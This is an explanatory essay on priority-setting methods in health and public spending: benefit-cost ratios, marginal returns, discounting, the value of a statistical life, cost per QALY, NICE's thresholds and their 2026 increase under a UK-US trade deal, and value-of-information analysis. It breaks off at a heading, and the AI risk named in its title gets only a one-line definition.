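# Priority-setting methods in public health, science funding and policy economics, and what they imply for AI risk

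## How competing problems are compared under a fixed budget

Priority setting means deciding which problem gets the next pound or dollar when there is not enough money for all of them. Health services do it when they choose which treatments to pay for, and finance ministries do it when they choose between a road and a flood barrier. Economists, doctors and civil servants have built formal methods for such choices, including benefit-cost analysis, rankings of treatments by cost and health gained, and national registers of risks. Economists have recently applied some of these methods to AI risk, meaning the risk of catastrophic harm from advanced AI, through misuse or systems that escape human control. The methods measure different things, but most draw on the same few ideas from economics.

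### Opportunity cost and the benefit-cost ratio

Viscusi (1993) calculated in *The Value of Risks to Life and Health*, a survey of what people pay for safety, that if the United States spent its entire national product on preventing fatal accidents, it would have only $55 million per death and nothing left for food. Money spent on one purpose can't be spent on another, and the benefit it would have brought in its best alternative use is called the opportunity cost.

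The economist Nancy Stokey sat on the panel of the Copenhagen Consensus, in which eight economists ranked ways of spending $50 billion on the world's problems. In *Giving Aid Effectively* (2006), she shows how to choose under a fixed budget, using an example of five projects costing $10 million each. A project's benefit-cost ratio is its benefits divided by its costs, or the value bought per dollar.

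| Project | Cost ($m) | Benefit ($m) | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 200 | 20 |
| A | 10 | 120 | 12 |
| E | 10 | 90 | 9 |
| D | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |

Project B costs more than it returns, so it should be rejected whatever the budget. A funder with unlimited money should fund the other four projects. A funder with $10 million should fund only C, and one with $20 million should fund C and A. On the smaller budget, choosing A instead of C would forgo $80 million in benefits, even though A returns twelve times its cost.

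All five projects cost the same, so ranking them by net benefit (benefits minus costs) would give the same order. When costs are unequal, the two rankings can differ. Suppose a funder has $10 million and can buy either one project costing $10 million with benefits of $30 million, or five small ones costing $2 million each with benefits of $10 million each. The big project has a net benefit of $20 million, against $8 million for each small one, but the five small ones together yield $40 million. The economics blog post *322. NPV versus BCR part 1*, from Pannell Discussions, therefore advises ranking unrelated projects by benefit-cost ratio whenever the budget is limited. As a minor exception, a slightly different selection may do better if projects are all-or-nothing and the ranking leaves some money unspent.

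The ratio also depends on which costs go in the denominator. For example, if a regulation costs a ministry $10 million and businesses $30 million, and brings benefits of $90 million, dividing by all the costs gives 2.25. Pannell Discussions recommends dividing only by the money that comes out of the limited budget and subtracting the other costs from the benefits, which gives (90 − 30) ÷ 10 = 6. The *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, calls the first figure the benefit-cost ratio and the second the "return on public sector cost". Anyone comparing ratios from different studies needs to know which one each study uses.

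People disagree about whether ratios can rank projects of quite different kinds. Stokey thinks they can compare a health project, an irrigation scheme and a school-building programme, and that calculating the ratios at least makes everyone's assumptions explicit. The *Green Book* limits such figures to comparing options that serve the same objective, and HM Treasury, in *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*, adds that it does not simply rank projects with different objectives by ratio when it allocates funds. Caution makes sense because some benefits, such as national security, are hard to price. Ratios for two routes of the same bypass will probably leave out much the same things, but those for a bypass and a warship will not. Still, somebody has to divide the money between transport and defence, and without a calculation, that person has to compare the two by judgement alone.

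### The next dollar

Unlike a project, which has a definite cost and benefit, a problem such as malaria or road deaths can absorb almost any amount of money, and the return changes as spending increases. Funders should base decisions on the marginal return, which is the extra benefit from the next unit of spending. Neither the size of the problem nor the average return on past spending reliably indicates the marginal return.

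Suppose a common disease kills 100,000 people a year and a rare one kills 1,000. The health service already spends $500 million a year on the common disease and prevents 50,000 further deaths, an average of 100 per million dollars. Most of these are prevented by a cheap vaccine that already reaches nearly everyone, and the remaining deaths are hard to prevent. Hardly anyone has worked on the rare disease, so easy ways to prevent deaths from it are still available.

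| Deaths prevented by | 1st extra $1m | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common disease | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Rare disease | 20 | 12 | 6 | 3 |

If a funder with $4 million to add funds whichever disease kills more people, all of it goes to the common disease and prevents 18 deaths. Giving it all to the rare disease prevents 41. The best split gives $3 million to the rare disease and $1 million to the common one, and prevents 43.

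*Health economics and emergence from COVID-19 lockdown* (Donaldson and Mitton, 2020) illustrates the general procedure with a choice between heart and hip operations. If the next pound would do more good in heart surgery, it should move there from hip surgery. Doctors treat the patients with most to gain first, so each extra heart operation does a little less good than the last, and each hip operation withdrawn would have done a little more. Money should keep moving until the two marginal returns are equal. The procedure depends on returns falling steadily. Half a vaccine development programme prevents no deaths, so it makes sense to assess the programme as a whole.

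Viscusi's own example uses his table of hazards, which puts the yearly risk of death at 1 in 6,000 from an asteroid strike and 1 in 10,000 from accidents at work. The asteroid figure is hard to believe as a yearly risk, since it would mean an average of some 900,000 deaths a year worldwide. Even taking it at face value, he argues, few people would move money from workplace safety to asteroids, because what counts is how much a given sum can reduce the risk and how much society values that reduction. The cost per life saved varied enormously among US safety rules: $200,000 for fire protection in aircraft cabins, $1.3 million for car side door standards, and $72 billion for a proposed workplace limit on formaldehyde. At the cabin price, $72 billion would save 360,000 people, though no one could actually save that many people at that price.

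Very large purchases are another problem for marginal reasoning. Charlton (2022), in *The ethics of aggregation in cost-effectiveness analysis*, compares a health budget to a full bookshelf. A book's thickness is the total cost of a treatment and its height is the health gained per unit of cost, so the area of the spine is the total health gained. A new book should be added only if it is at least as tall as the shortest one on the shelf. But a very thick book pushes off the shortest and then several taller ones, so comparing it only with the shortest is not enough. Sofosbuvir, a cure for hepatitis C, was a purchase of this kind. Treating every eligible patient would have cost at least a tenth of the yearly medicines bill in each of 30 countries that the World Health Organization (WHO) studied.

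Some economists conclude that costly treatments should face a stricter cut-off. Charlton objects that one drug costing $100 million a year displaces as much care as four drugs costing $5, $25, $30 and $40 million, so a health service cannot justify rejecting the one and accepting the four on efficiency grounds. That seems right, and it also means that the opportunity cost depends on total new spending, regardless of how many drugs make it up.

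### Costs and benefits in different years

Costs usually come before benefits. To put them on one scale, economists reduce future amounts by a yearly percentage, the discount rate. A benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years is worth *B* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t* today, where *r* is the rate. One justification is opportunity cost again. $100 invested at 5% grows to $115.76 in three years, so a project that returns less than that on the same terms is a worse use of the money. The *Green Book* gives another justification, that people generally prefer to have benefits sooner and pay costs later. The two justifications can lead to different rates.

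Over a few years, the discount rate matters little. Stokey's example is a project that costs $100 now and pays $100 a year for five years. The table shows its benefit-cost ratio, recalculated for payments that begin next year and for the same payments a century later.

| Discount rate | Paid in years 1 to 5 | Paid in years 101 to 105 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 2% | 4.71 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 4.33 | 0.03 |

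(Her essay gives 0.62 and 0.025 for the two late cases, a small discrepancy that doesn't affect her point.) Over a hundred years, compounding divides a benefit by about 7 at 2% and by about 131 at 5%. So the same project can be an excellent buy, a poor one or a nearly total waste depending only on the discount rate, about which reasonable people disagree. Governments set official rates for their own departments. For any problem whose worst effects are generations away, the choice of rate can determine the result regardless of the evidence about the problem itself.

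### Putting a price on small risks

Many of the most important benefits are prevented deaths, which have no market price, so analysts usually price small changes in the risk of death instead. Thomas Schelling introduced the "value of a statistical life" (VSL) in 1968, hoping to avoid the moral difficulty of valuing lives by talking about risks. In *Retrospectives*, a history of the idea, Banzhaf (2014) judges that the VSL made this difficulty worse.

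The arithmetic at least is simple. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Mortality Risk Valuation*, imagines 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Put as a formula:

VSL = willingness to pay ÷ change in risk = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

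The result is a rate of exchange between money and small risks. EPA stresses that this rate does not measure what a person or group would pay to save a particular individual from certain death.

Researchers estimate willingness to pay from surveys or behaviour, above all from wages. If a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death pays $1,000 a year more than an otherwise similar job, the implied VSL is again $10 million. Such comparisons are hard because jobs and workers also differ in other ways. Viscusi points out that the best-paid jobs tend to be safe, which hides the premium for danger unless the researcher allows for education and experience. Workers who take dangerous jobs may also mind danger less than other people do.

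Willingness to pay also rises with income. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, scale the value of a statistical life (VSL) in proportion to national income per head, so preventing a death is assigned a lower monetary value in a poor country than in a rich one. They say analysts must therefore report separately who gains and who pays.

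Willingness to pay for small reductions in risk also can't simply be scaled up to the large risks of a catastrophe. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk would, at the same rate, pay $1 million to remove a 1-in-10 risk, but most people do not have $1 million. Hammitt, in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, notes that a US value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $10 million makes preventing 100,000 deaths from the disease worth $1 trillion. He gives reasons to think this is too large, including that the reductions in risk are no longer small. For the same reason, *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* adjusts the VSL in a model where the yearly risk of death approaches 1 in 100.

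### Losses that may never happen

Rare disasters are harder to account for than regular losses, but analysts can compare the two using expected loss. They calculate it by multiplying the size of each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results. A flood that does $10 million of damage every year has an expected loss of $10 million a year. A disaster that has a 1% chance of striking in any year and would do $2 billion of damage has an expected loss of $20 million a year, although on average it does no damage in 99 years out of 100.

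In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017) estimated the expected annual losses from pandemic influenza by multiplying the yearly probability of pandemics of each severity by the losses they would cause. The expected losses were 720,000 deaths and about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of global income. Most of that comes from rare, severe pandemics, which have left few records, and they call their estimates relatively crude. The $500 billion also includes the value of lives lost, measured using the value of a statistical life (VSL). Earlier studies that counted only lost income put the expected loss at about $80 billion a year.

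The expected loss of $500 billion measures only the size of the problem. To judge a remedy, a funder also has to know how much of that loss it would remove. If a preparedness programme cost $1 billion a year and cut the loss by 1%, it would save $5 billion and have a benefit-cost ratio of 5. If it cut the loss by only 0.1%, it would save $500 million, which is less than it cost.

### The methods in use

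The main methods apply these ideas in different units, and some of them leave out the cost of a remedy altogether.

| Method | Who uses it | What it compares | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per QALY | Health services | A new treatment with existing care | Money per year of life, weighted for quality of health |
| Value of information | Health services and research funders | Deciding now with deciding after more research | Money or health gained |
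| Burden of disease | WHO and health ministries | Diseases, injuries and their causes | DALYs, years of healthy life lost |
| Cost per DALY | Global health funders | Interventions against different diseases | Money per healthy year saved |
| Benefit-cost analysis | Finance ministries and regulators | Options for a project or rule | Money |
| Copenhagen Consensus | Panels of economists | Remedies for unlike global problems | Mainly benefit-cost ratios |
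| Research portfolios | Public research funders | Fields and projects | Burden, expected returns or expert scores |
| Risk registers | National governments | Hazards such as floods and pandemics | Likelihood and impact |

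## Cost per QALY and the threshold for paying

Before a health service pays for a new treatment, it needs to know how much health the treatment adds and at what cost. Estimating both is called health technology assessment, where "technology" means any drug, device, test or operation. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) carries out these assessments for the National Health Service (NHS) and judges value for money by the cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY).

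### Building the QALY

A hip replacement relieves pain but hardly lengthens life, while a cancer drug may add months of life but make them unpleasant. Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) put both on one scale by weighting each year of life by its quality, with 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as death. States that people consider worse than death get negative weights.

The weights come from the general public. In a time trade-off interview, a researcher describes a state of ill health and asks how many years in full health would be just as good as ten years in that state. Someone who answers seven would give up three years of life to avoid the illness, so the state gets a weight of 0.7.

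Researchers can't hold such interviews about every patient's condition, so NICE prefers a short questionnaire, the EQ-5D. As NICE explains, patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version offers five answers to each question, giving 3,125 combinations. Researchers ask members of the public to value a sample of these, then fit a formula, known as a value set, that gives a weight for every combination. People in different countries judge the same health states differently, so each country needs its own value set.

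Suppose patients with some disease now live for four years at a weight of 0.5, which makes 2 QALYs. A new drug would give them six years at 0.75, or 4.5 QALYs. The gain is 2.5 QALYs, of which 1 comes from better health in the first four years and 1.5 from the two extra years. (In practice NICE would also discount the later years.)

### The ICER and net health benefit

If the new drug costs £100,000 per patient and existing care costs £20,000, the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost divided by the extra health:

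ICER = (cost of new − cost of existing) ÷ (QALYs with new − QALYs with existing) = £80,000 ÷ 2.5 = £32,000 per QALY

NICE compares this figure with a cost-effectiveness threshold, the most that the NHS will normally pay for a QALY. Economists can express the same comparison as an amount of health:

Net health benefit = QALYs gained − (extra cost ÷ threshold)

The last term is the health that the money would have bought elsewhere at the threshold price. *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of pay-for-performance in primary care in the UK*, an assessment of an NHS bonus scheme for family doctors, uses this measure to weigh the gains of patients who benefit against the losses of everyone else. Other analysts prefer to work in money. The formula in *Cost-effectiveness of out-of-hospital continuous positive airway pressure for acute respiratory failure* multiplies the QALYs by the threshold and subtracts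 the cost. At £30,000 per QALY, the example drug has a net monetary benefit of £75,000 − £80,000, or −£5,000. The two versions always give the same answer on whether a treatment is worth buying.

For the example drug, the answer depends on the threshold:

| Threshold per QALY | QALYs that £80,000 would buy elsewhere | Net health benefit |
|---|---|---|
| £12,936 | 6.18 | −3.68 |
| £20,000 | 4.00 | −1.50 |
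| £30,000 | 2.67 | −0.17 |
| £35,000 | 2.29 | +0.21 |

### Two meanings of the threshold

Economists use "threshold" for two different quantities. One is the amount of spending that displaces one QALY elsewhere. If the NHS budget is fixed, for example, this is how much a new drug must cost before other patients lose one QALY. The other is what society is willing to pay for a QALY, which researchers can estimate in much the same way as the value of a statistical life.

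The amount people would pay for a QALY can differ from what it costs the health service to produce one. Suppose people would pay £30,000 and the NHS can produce a QALY for £13,000. That is a good argument for a bigger NHS budget, since each extra £30,000 would buy 2.3 QALYs, but it doesn't justify spending £30,000 of the existing budget on a drug that yields only one. *Country-Level Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds* makes this point about several well-known figures, including the $50,000 often used in the United States and WHO's one to three times national income per head. These figures seem to be based on willingness to pay, yet health services have applied them to individual treatments within a fixed budget.

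NICE's manual adopts the first meaning, but its range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY was not based on any measurement of displaced health. According to *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026), the range came from the judgement of the people who set up the system, when nobody had the evidence to do better.

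### Measuring what the NHS gives up

Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for the estimation of the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*, tried to supply that evidence by comparing local areas rather than tracing which services hospitals cut when a new drug arrives. In 2008, 152 local bodies called primary care trusts controlled nearly all NHS spending in England, and their accounts divided it among 23 disease categories. The researchers compared this spending with deaths in 2008 to 2010.

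Simply comparing spending and deaths across areas would mislead, because areas with sicker people receive more money and also have more deaths. The researchers therefore used instrumental variables, which were socioeconomic characteristics that predict an area's spending but should affect deaths only through that spending. They estimated how a change in the total budget alters spending on each category, and then how that spending alters deaths from the diseases in the category. The death records were sufficient for the second estimate in only 11 of the 23 categories.

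To turn deaths into years of life, the researchers assumed that a person whose death the NHS prevents then faces the same risks as anyone else of that age and sex. *Estimating Social Variation in the Health Effects of Changes in Health Care* reports the result as £17,663 per year of life. To get to QALYs, they made the bolder assumption that if extra spending cut the years of life lost to a disease by 1%, it also cut the disease's whole burden by 1%, including the years that patients spend in poor health. For the 12 categories without an estimate for deaths, they used the overall percentage from the other 11. The central result was £12,936 per QALY.

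At that figure, a drug that costs the NHS £30,000 for each QALY gained displaces about 2.3 QALYs elsewhere (30,000 ÷ 12,936). Claxton and colleagues give the example of ranibizumab, a drug for an eye complication of diabetes. At its original price, it would have cost up to £80 million a year and displaced 6,184 QALYs, a loss that includes 411 additional deaths. Most of those deaths would have been among patients with circulatory, respiratory or digestive disease or cancer, who would not have known that spending on ranibizumab was the cause.

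Barnsley, Karlsberg-Schaffer and Sussex, in *Critique of CHE Research Paper 81*, called the study an excellent attempt at a difficult question but opposed lowering NICE's range to match it. The Office of Health Economics (OHE), which receives money from the drug industry's trade association, published the critique. Its main objection was that a shortage of data had forced the researchers to make many strong assumptions (OHE, 2015).

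*The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* (Zamora and Towse, 2023) showed how much some of those assumptions matter. Claxton and colleagues had estimated an 89% probability that the true figure is below £20,000, but that probability accounts only for statistical error in the estimated effect of spending on deaths, not for doubts about the later steps. For instance, Claxton's team scaled up their separate estimates for the 23 categories because these did not add up to the full change in spending. Without the scaling, the central figure is £18,317. Zamora and Towse found several plausible sets of assumptions that put it between £20,000 and £30,000.

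The step from deaths to quality of life looks like the weakest. In the ranibizumab case, 4,987 of the 6,184 lost QALYs, about four fifths, are losses in patients' quality of life, which the researchers inferred from deaths rather than observed. The errors need not all run in one direction, though. Claxton and colleagues counted only one year of effects, which misses much of the benefit of prevention and makes health look more expensive than it is. They also found that spending changes had larger health effects in trusts under financial pressure, where cuts are more likely. On balance, they thought £12,936 per QALY was, if anything, too high.

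Later estimates are mostly lower. Zamora and Towse list one study that estimated £5,000 to £15,000 per QALY and another that estimated £5,000 to £10,000, both for the decade to 2012/13. The convergence that Vallejo-Torres and colleagues find remarkable is less impressive than it sounds, because much the same group of researchers produced the estimates and reused the 2015 assumptions for converting deaths into QALYs. The evidence favours a figure below £20,000 but does not show how far below.

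Prices have also risen since 2008, but adjusting for inflation is not straightforward. Between 2007 and 2008, NHS spending rose by 6% but the estimated cost of a QALY fell by 5%, apparently because the NHS became more productive and moved money towards more valuable care.

The UK's Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) uses this work when it assesses the effects of its own policies, assuming £15,000 per QALY, according to *Resource allocation in public sector programmes*. However, the government rejected a proposal to apply the same figure to vaccines.

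### The 2026 increase

In April 2026 NICE's standard range rose to £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. The increase followed a deal that the UK and US governments announced on 1 December 2025, not a new estimate of displaced health. Before the deal, the United States had threatened tariffs on medicines, and drug companies had warned that they would invest elsewhere.

Under the US Trade Representative's *Arrangement Between the Government of the United States of America* (2026), the UK agrees to the new range and to pay 25% more for newly launched medicines. It also agrees to double spending on new medicines from 0.3% of national income to 0.6% by 2036. In return, the US will not impose new tariffs on British medicines before January 2029, provided that the large British companies sign their own agreements.

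NICE had always set its own threshold, so ministers first had to give themselves the power to direct NICE on it. In DHSC's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), the government argues that elected politicians should decide how much of the health budget goes to new treatments, which the threshold determines. The power covers only the thresholds for medicines and other technologies that NICE formally appraises, and NICE keeps control of its other methods. NICE no longer has to consult the public when it changes its methods to follow a ministerial direction. Of the 203 people and organisations that responded to the proposals, 76% opposed dropping the duty to consult, and many feared political interference.

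There is a reasonable case for ministers setting the threshold. OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* suggests that it should reflect society's priorities, which may include attracting research and economic growth as well as health. But OHE notes that ministers have no set process for reviewing evidence before they change the threshold. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection, asking why analysts should measure costs and QALYs so carefully if NICE compares them with a threshold that comes from a trade negotiation.

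How much patients gain depends on whether the extra money pays for more medicines or higher prices. NICE (2025) already recommended 91% of the medicines it evaluated, around 70 a year, and forecast that the higher range would add three to five. Companies may charge more for medicines that would have been recommended anyway. At £30,000 per QALY, the maker of a drug that adds 2.5 QALYs can charge up to £75,000 more than existing care costs, and at £35,000 it can charge up to £87,500 more. If it charges the maximum, the extra £12,500 buys no additional health and, at Claxton's figure, displaces nearly one QALY per patient.

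In *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (July 2026), Cross, Claxton and Hill estimate that the deal will cost the English NHS a total of £44.7 billion by the end of 2036. If the NHS gets no extra money to cover this, they estimate that the deal will lead to 229,000 additional deaths. They also doubt that the tariff promise is worth much now that the US Supreme Court has reduced the threatened rate from 100% to 10%.

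A reply, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, objects that this calculation gives no value to the health that the medicines produce. It also ignores the fall in a drug's price, often by more than 90%, once competitors can copy it. The calculation leaves out investment too. AstraZeneca had paused a £200 million expansion in Cambridge in 2025, but after the deal it announced £300 million of British projects and credited the new prices. The reply adds that the same method would attribute 110,000 to 130,000 deaths to recent pay rises for hospital doctors.

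The first objection is a good one, at least for drugs that would otherwise have come late or never. The comparison with pay is weaker, because unfunded pay rises do displace other care. Counting only the deaths caused by costs can't show whether either policy was worth it. DHSC has an assessment of the deal's effects but had not published it by July 2026. In September, six parliamentary committee chairs asked the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, to examine the deal's value for money (Bone, 2026, *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal*).

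Early results only hint at the effect of the change. The consultants Andrews and Macaulay, in *Have NICE's Increased Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds Improved Technology Appraisal Outcomes?*, found that 42.3% of appraisals ended in a recommendation in the three months after it, compared with 33.0% in 2025. Their rates are far below NICE's figure of 91% partly because they include appraisals that ended when companies submitted no evidence. The sample is small, and NICE had put borderline cases on hold until the new range applied, which would have shifted approvals into those three months. Marshall (2026), in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, reports that the industry's trade association made that estimate in November. It does not account for patients who lose out from the change.

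### Whose QALYs count for more

If a QALY counts the same whoever receives it, extending a disabled person's life counts for less than extending a healthy person's life for the same number of years. Suppose two people have the same fatal infection, and a drug would give each of them ten more years. One would live those years in full health, while the other has a permanent disability with a weight of 0.6. The drug gains 10 QALYs for the first and 6 for the second, so at £30,000 per QALY the NHS could justify paying £300,000 to save the first but only £180,000 to save the second.

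NICE assesses a treatment for everyone with a condition, rather than choosing between individual patients in this way. But the same problem arises when the condition is disabling, since a drug that extends life without relieving the disability produces fewer QALYs. The weights are also open to challenge, because people who live with a disability often rate their own lives higher than the public does.

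Giving every year of life a weight of 1 would remove the discrimination, but curing the disability would then add no QALYs. One compromise, the "equal value of life years gained", counts added years at the same weight for everyone and uses quality weights only for improvements in years patients would have lived anyway. But a drug that adds a year in severe pain then scores the same as one that adds a year in good health.

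Many people think a QALY matters more when it goes to someone who is very ill. Since 2022 NICE has given extra weight to such gains, replacing an earlier allowance for treatments at the end of life. It compares the QALYs that patients can expect under existing care with what they could have expected without the disease. NICE multiplies the treatment's QALY gain by 1.2 if patients lose at least 12 QALYs or 85% of the total, and by 1.7 if they lose at least 18 QALYs or 95%.

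If the example drug's patients could have expected 16 QALYs without the disease and existing care gives them 2, they lose 14, or 88%. The drug's gain of 2.5 QALYs then counts as 3, and the ICER falls from £32,000 to about £26,700, which would have been within even the old range. With the larger weight, the top of the new range rises to £59,500 for each unweighted QALY, enough to displace 4.6 QALYs at Claxton's figure. Some of the patients who lose those 4.6 QALYs may also be severely ill. Claxton and colleagues therefore argue that any weight for the patients who gain must also apply to those who lose, but NICE applies its weights only to the patients who gain.

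NICE makes its largest exception for ultra-rare diseases, where it accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY because companies find it hard to develop drugs and gather evidence about them when there are very few patients. It reserves the top of this range for treatments that give each patient at least 30 extra QALYs. At £300,000, each QALY gained displaces about 23 QALYs for other patients. The total loss stays modest while few patients qualify, but the rule is hard to defend to someone with an equally severe but more common disease. Several respondents to the government's consultation complained of a "cliff edge" between these thresholds and the standard ones.

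The disability objection has shaped American law. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to rank treatments for poorer residents, partly because the ranking relied on the public's ratings of life with a disability. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 then barred Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide coverage. American negotiators nevertheless included such a threshold for the NHS in the 2026 deal.

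## Uncertain evidence and the value of more research in health technology assessment

Every number that goes into an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is an estimate. Trials are often small and short, and NICE usually has to decide on a drug around the time it reaches the market, when there is the least evidence about it. Health economists have methods for deciding whether to pay for a treatment despite this uncertainty, and for estimating how much it would be worth paying for more research.

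### Probabilistic sensitivity analysis

Suppose a treatment costs the NHS about £20,000 more per patient than existing care and adds about 0.9 QALYs. At £25,000 per QALY, the bottom of NICE's current range, the added health is worth £22,500, so the net benefit is £2,500.

To find out how much this result depends on uncertain inputs, analysts run a probabilistic sensitivity analysis. They replace each input with a probability distribution, such as a bell curve centred on the trial's result. A computer draws one value at random from each distribution, calculates the net benefit, and repeats the process thousands of times. Five of the draws might look like this:

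| Draw | QALYs gained | Extra cost | Net benefit at £25,000 per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | £21,000 | £9,000 |
| 2 | 0.6 | £19,000 | −£4,000 |
| 3 | 0.9 | £22,000 | £500 |
| 4 | 1.5 | £18,000 | £19,500 |
| 5 | 0.3 | £20,000 | −£12,500 |

The average is still £2,500, but the treatment is worth buying in only three draws out of five. Analysts then repeat the count at other thresholds. The treatment is worth buying in 20% of these draws at £15,000 per QALY, 60% at £25,000 and 80% at £35,000. A graph of these percentages against the threshold is called a cost-effectiveness acceptability curve.

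NICE (2022), in a manual last updated in March 2026, asks companies for the percentages at £25,000 and £35,000. It also prefers averaging the results of all draws to calculating one result from the best guess for each input, because the two can differ. For example, patients live for an average of about 10 years if their yearly risk of death is 10%, and about 3.3 years if it is 30%. If the two risks are equally likely, the average survival is about 6.7 years, but calculating it from the average risk of 20% gives only 5 years.

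An acceptability curve shows how likely a treatment is to be a bad buy, but not how large the loss would be. A treatment with a 40% chance of a £30,000 net benefit and a 60% chance of a £10,000 loss will probably be a mistake, but its expected net benefit is £6,000. NICE therefore wants the graph to also show which option has the highest expected net benefit.

### Adopting on the average

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose from here on that the treatment costs exactly £20,000 more and adds either 1.5 or 0.3 QALYs, with equal probability. The net benefit is then either £17,500 or −£12,500, and the average is still £2,500.

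A conventional statistical test checks whether the evidence for a positive net benefit is strong enough to rule out chance, usually at the 5% level, and this treatment would fail it badly. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that the test has no bearing on the decision. Patients will get either the new treatment or the old one, and refusing the new one can also be a mistake. The health service should pick whichever has the higher expected net benefit, however uncertain it is. Holding out for statistical significance would cost an average of £2,500 per patient, or £25 million for 10,000 patients. In Claxton's view, the uncertainty matters only to the separate decision of whether to pay for more research.

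The argument had a large influence in England. NICE's 2008 methods guide required probabilistic analysis and recommended estimating the value of further evidence, according to *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, the University of York's account of work there by Claxton and others.

*The Precautionary Principle, Evidence-Based Medicine, and Decision Theory in Public Health Evaluation* points out that a health service can pool risk across many independent projects. This weakens a risk-averse payer's reason for refusing any one gamble with a positive average payoff. If the NHS adopted 100 treatments like this one, each for the same number of patients, the chance of an overall loss would be about 4%, compared with 50% for a single treatment.

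Pooling works less well when the errors have a common cause. If companies' models generally exaggerate how long benefits last, many treatments will do worse than expected at the same time. NICE considers uncertainty as well as the average. Its committees are normally more cautious when the evidence is weaker, and want more certainty about treatments that will cost the NHS a lot. They can accept more uncertainty for rare diseases, children and complex new technologies, where good evidence is hard to get. Extra caution about big purchases can make sense even for a payer who is indifferent to risk, because research is worth more when more patients could benefit from it.

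### Putting a value on information

When the budget is fixed, a decision that turns out wrong costs patients health, as Fenwick, Steuten and Knies (2020), in *Value of information analysis for research decisions*, explain, so evidence that might prevent the mistake has a value. The simplest measure of it is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is how much better the NHS would do on average if it could learn the truth before deciding:

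EVPI = average of (net benefit of the best option in each case) − net benefit of the option that is best on average

| Policy | If it adds 1.5 QALYs | If it adds 0.3 QALYs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | £17,500 | −£12,500 | £2,500 |
| Keep existing care | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Learn the truth, then choose | £17,500 | £0 | £8,750 |

Perfect information is worth £8,750 − £2,500 = £6,250 per patient, or £62.5 million if 10,000 patients will need the treatment. No real study removes all uncertainty, so this is the most that research could be worth. In a full probabilistic analysis, the analyst makes the same calculation across the draws. In the five draws above, choosing the better option each time would give an average of £5,800, so perfect information would be worth £3,300 per patient.

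A similar calculation for a single input shows which facts are worth finding out. Suppose the treatment's extra cost is also uncertain, and could be £18,000 or £22,000 with equal chance. Learning the true cost would be worth nothing, because the expected health gain is worth £22,500 and the NHS would adopt the treatment either way. If the cost could instead be £14,000 or £26,000, learning it would be worth £1,750 per patient, because half the time the NHS would reject the treatment and avoid an expected loss of £3,500.

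*The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention* applied these measures to a health programme for new university students in the UK. Perfect information was worth £39 per student, or £18.3 million for the 464,891 people who started university in 2012. Most of the uncertainty was about how much the programme increased physical activity and how many non-smokers would take up smoking without it.

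The value of a particular study, known as the expected value of sample information, depends on how likely the study is to change the decision. Suppose a trial would give the right answer 80% of the time. After a favourable result, the expected net benefit of adoption would rise to £11,500. After an unfavourable one, it would fall to −£6,500, so the NHS would keep existing care, with a net benefit of zero. The average of £11,500 and zero is £5,750, which makes the trial worth £3,250 per patient, about half the value of perfect information. A trial that was right only 55% of the time would be worth nothing, because adoption would still have an expected net benefit of £1,000 even after an unfavourable result.

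### When adoption is hard to reverse

Claxton's two decisions are separate only if adopting a treatment doesn't affect the research, but it often does. *Informing a decision framework* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2012) explains that once NICE has approved a drug, the company has little reason to pay for another trial. Doctors are also unlikely to think it ethical to enrol patients in a trial where some would not get the approved drug.

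Suppose 1,000 patients a year need the example treatment for the next ten years, and the 80% trial costs £5 million and takes two years. Leaving aside discounting and the patients in the trial itself, the NHS has three options:

| Policy | Years 1 and 2 | Years 3 to 10 | Cost of trial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt without a trial | £5m | £20m | £0 | £25m |
| Adopt while the trial runs | £5m | £46m | £5m | £46m |
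| Wait for the trial | £0 | £46m | £5m | £41m |

It is best for the NHS to adopt the treatment while the trial runs, if it can. But if adoption would make the trial impossible, the NHS should wait, even though the treatment is already expected to be cost-effective.

Waiting can also be better when adoption commits money that the NHS can't get back. If the treatment needed another £12 million of equipment with no resale value, adopting during the trial would be worth £34 million. Waiting would be worth £35 million, because there is a 50% chance the trial would show that the equipment wasn't needed.

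The option of waiting also lowers the price that the NHS should accept. Going by the average alone, the NHS could pay up to £22,500 extra per patient. If adoption rules out the trial, adopting immediately is better than waiting only if the extra cost is below about £17,300. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues conclude that the price at which NICE should approve a drug outright, instead of restricting it to research, is always lower than the price based on expected cost-effectiveness.

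### Managed access

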